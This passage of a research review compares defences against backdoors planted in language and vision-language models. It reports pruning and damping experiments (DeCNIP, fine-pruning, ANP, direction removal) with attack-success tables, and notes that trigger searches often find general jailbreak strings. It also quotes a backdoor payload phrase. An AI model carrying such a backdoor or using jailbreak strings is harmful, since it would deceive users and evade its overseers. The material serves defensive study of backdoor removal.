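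Wanda's result on Llama-2-7B is hard to reconcile with BackdoorLLM, where the same method had no effect on jailbreaks of the same model. The tests may have pruned different amounts of the model or judged answers differently. If the judge counts only competent harmful answers, a damaged model will have a lower ASR, and Wanda cut this model's HumanEval score from 11% to 4%.

The damping factor was critical. Li, Han and colleagues varied it on models with the VPI backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR with the reconstructed triggers, then the HumanEval score.

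| Damping factor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full removal) | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 4.2% / 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 1.3% | 4.7% / 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% / 47.9% | 4.7% / 79.3% | 4.8% / 57.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% / 48.5% | 41.7% / 79.5% | 8.6% / 59.1% |
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% / 48.9% | 78.5% / 81.0% | 26.5% / 60.4% |

Removing these few neurons completely made all three models almost unable to program. They are therefore not dedicated to the backdoor, even though there are so few of them. The backdoor is localized in the sense that a small set of neurons controls it, but it shares those neurons with ordinary abilities. A single test could also have missed the damage. At a factor of 0.01, Gemma's score on everyday instructions fell by less than a point, from 69.1% to 68.4%. (The paper lists 0.01 as its main setting, but its main results match the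 ones for 0.1.)

For Qwen3, a damping factor of 0.1 worked, while 0.25 left an ASR of 42%. The programming scores were almost the same, so a defender who measured only ordinary abilities could not have told which factor worked. But DeCNIP reconstructs a substitute for the trigger, which the defender can use to estimate the ASR and tune the damping factor. After the repair, the ASR averaged about 3% with the reconstructed triggers and 2.5% with the original ones, which suggests that the reconstructed triggers give a reasonable estimate.

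### Did the search find the backdoor?

The strings that DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and bore little or no relation to the attackers' triggers. They worked about as well as the originals, with average ASRs of 80% and 82% on Llama-2-7B, for example. Li, Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the search exposes hidden triggers. But Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based searches, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreak strings, which make a model answer harmful requests without using the backdoor. Finding a string that works is therefore not good evidence that a model has a backdoor.

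The damping results are harder to dismiss, because damping the neurons chosen with the found strings also disabled the original triggers. Jailbreak strings and backdoors might both work by interfering with the neurons that lead to a refusal. If so, DeCNIP could succeed without finding the backdoor's own trigger, but that success would not extend to other kinds of backdoor. The search assumes that the trigger makes harmful prompts look harmless, so it has no obvious way to find a trigger that changes the tone of an answer or forces a refusal.

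The defender also had some advantages in the experiments. DeCNIP saves a string if its success rate exceeds 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. The defender's 50 harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, the dataset that Li, Han and colleagues also used to plant at least two of the backdoors. They chose $\eta$ and $\lambda$ separately for each model to keep the number of damped neurons reasonable.

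### Vision-language adapters

Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) don't require the trigger or a reconstruction of it. In October 2026, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tested both on the adapters of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. When an image contains the trigger, the backdoor makes the models write "you have been hacked lol" instead of the normal answer or in the middle of it. The attack success rate (ASR) is easier to measure when the backdoor produces a fixed phrase than when it changes the model's behavior. The averages below are calculated from the results for six attacks.

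| Model and task | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96% | 83% | 27% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 98% | 96% | 47% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99% | 51% | 44% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99% | 17% | 52% | 99% |

Fine-pruning did better than fine-tuning in three of the four rows. In the fourth, fine-tuning achieved its low ASR partly by ruining the model, whose score on clean questions fell from 84% to 9% for the Blended attack. Fine-pruning kept clean scores on this task at 84% or more.

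The results for individual attacks were inconsistent. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.6% in LLaVA captions but left it at 97% in Qwen3-VL captions. Against Blended, it never reduced the ASR below 55%. ANP did not change the ASR of any of the six attacks in Qwen3-VL captions. It rarely worked in LLaVA, and when it did, it could do more harm than good. It lowered the ASR of ISSBA on questions from 99% to 0.2%, but the score on clean questions fell from 66% to 18%.

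A few directions in the weight changes carry this backdoor, and a single direction can involve every neuron in a layer, which probably explains these failures. If a direction's strength is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, pruning 100 of them leaves 90% of it. Removing the directions instead of neurons reduced the ASR to 0% for all six attacks on both models and both tasks. This requires the adapter's weights from before fine-tuning and, in these tests, 64 clean examples. Keeping only those directions in the weight changes left a weak backdoor, so the backdoor also depends on what the adapter learned for its normal task.

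Fine-pruning sometimes stopped the backdoor even though it left these directions almost intact. On LLaVA captions, it brought the ASR of three of the six attacks below 4%.
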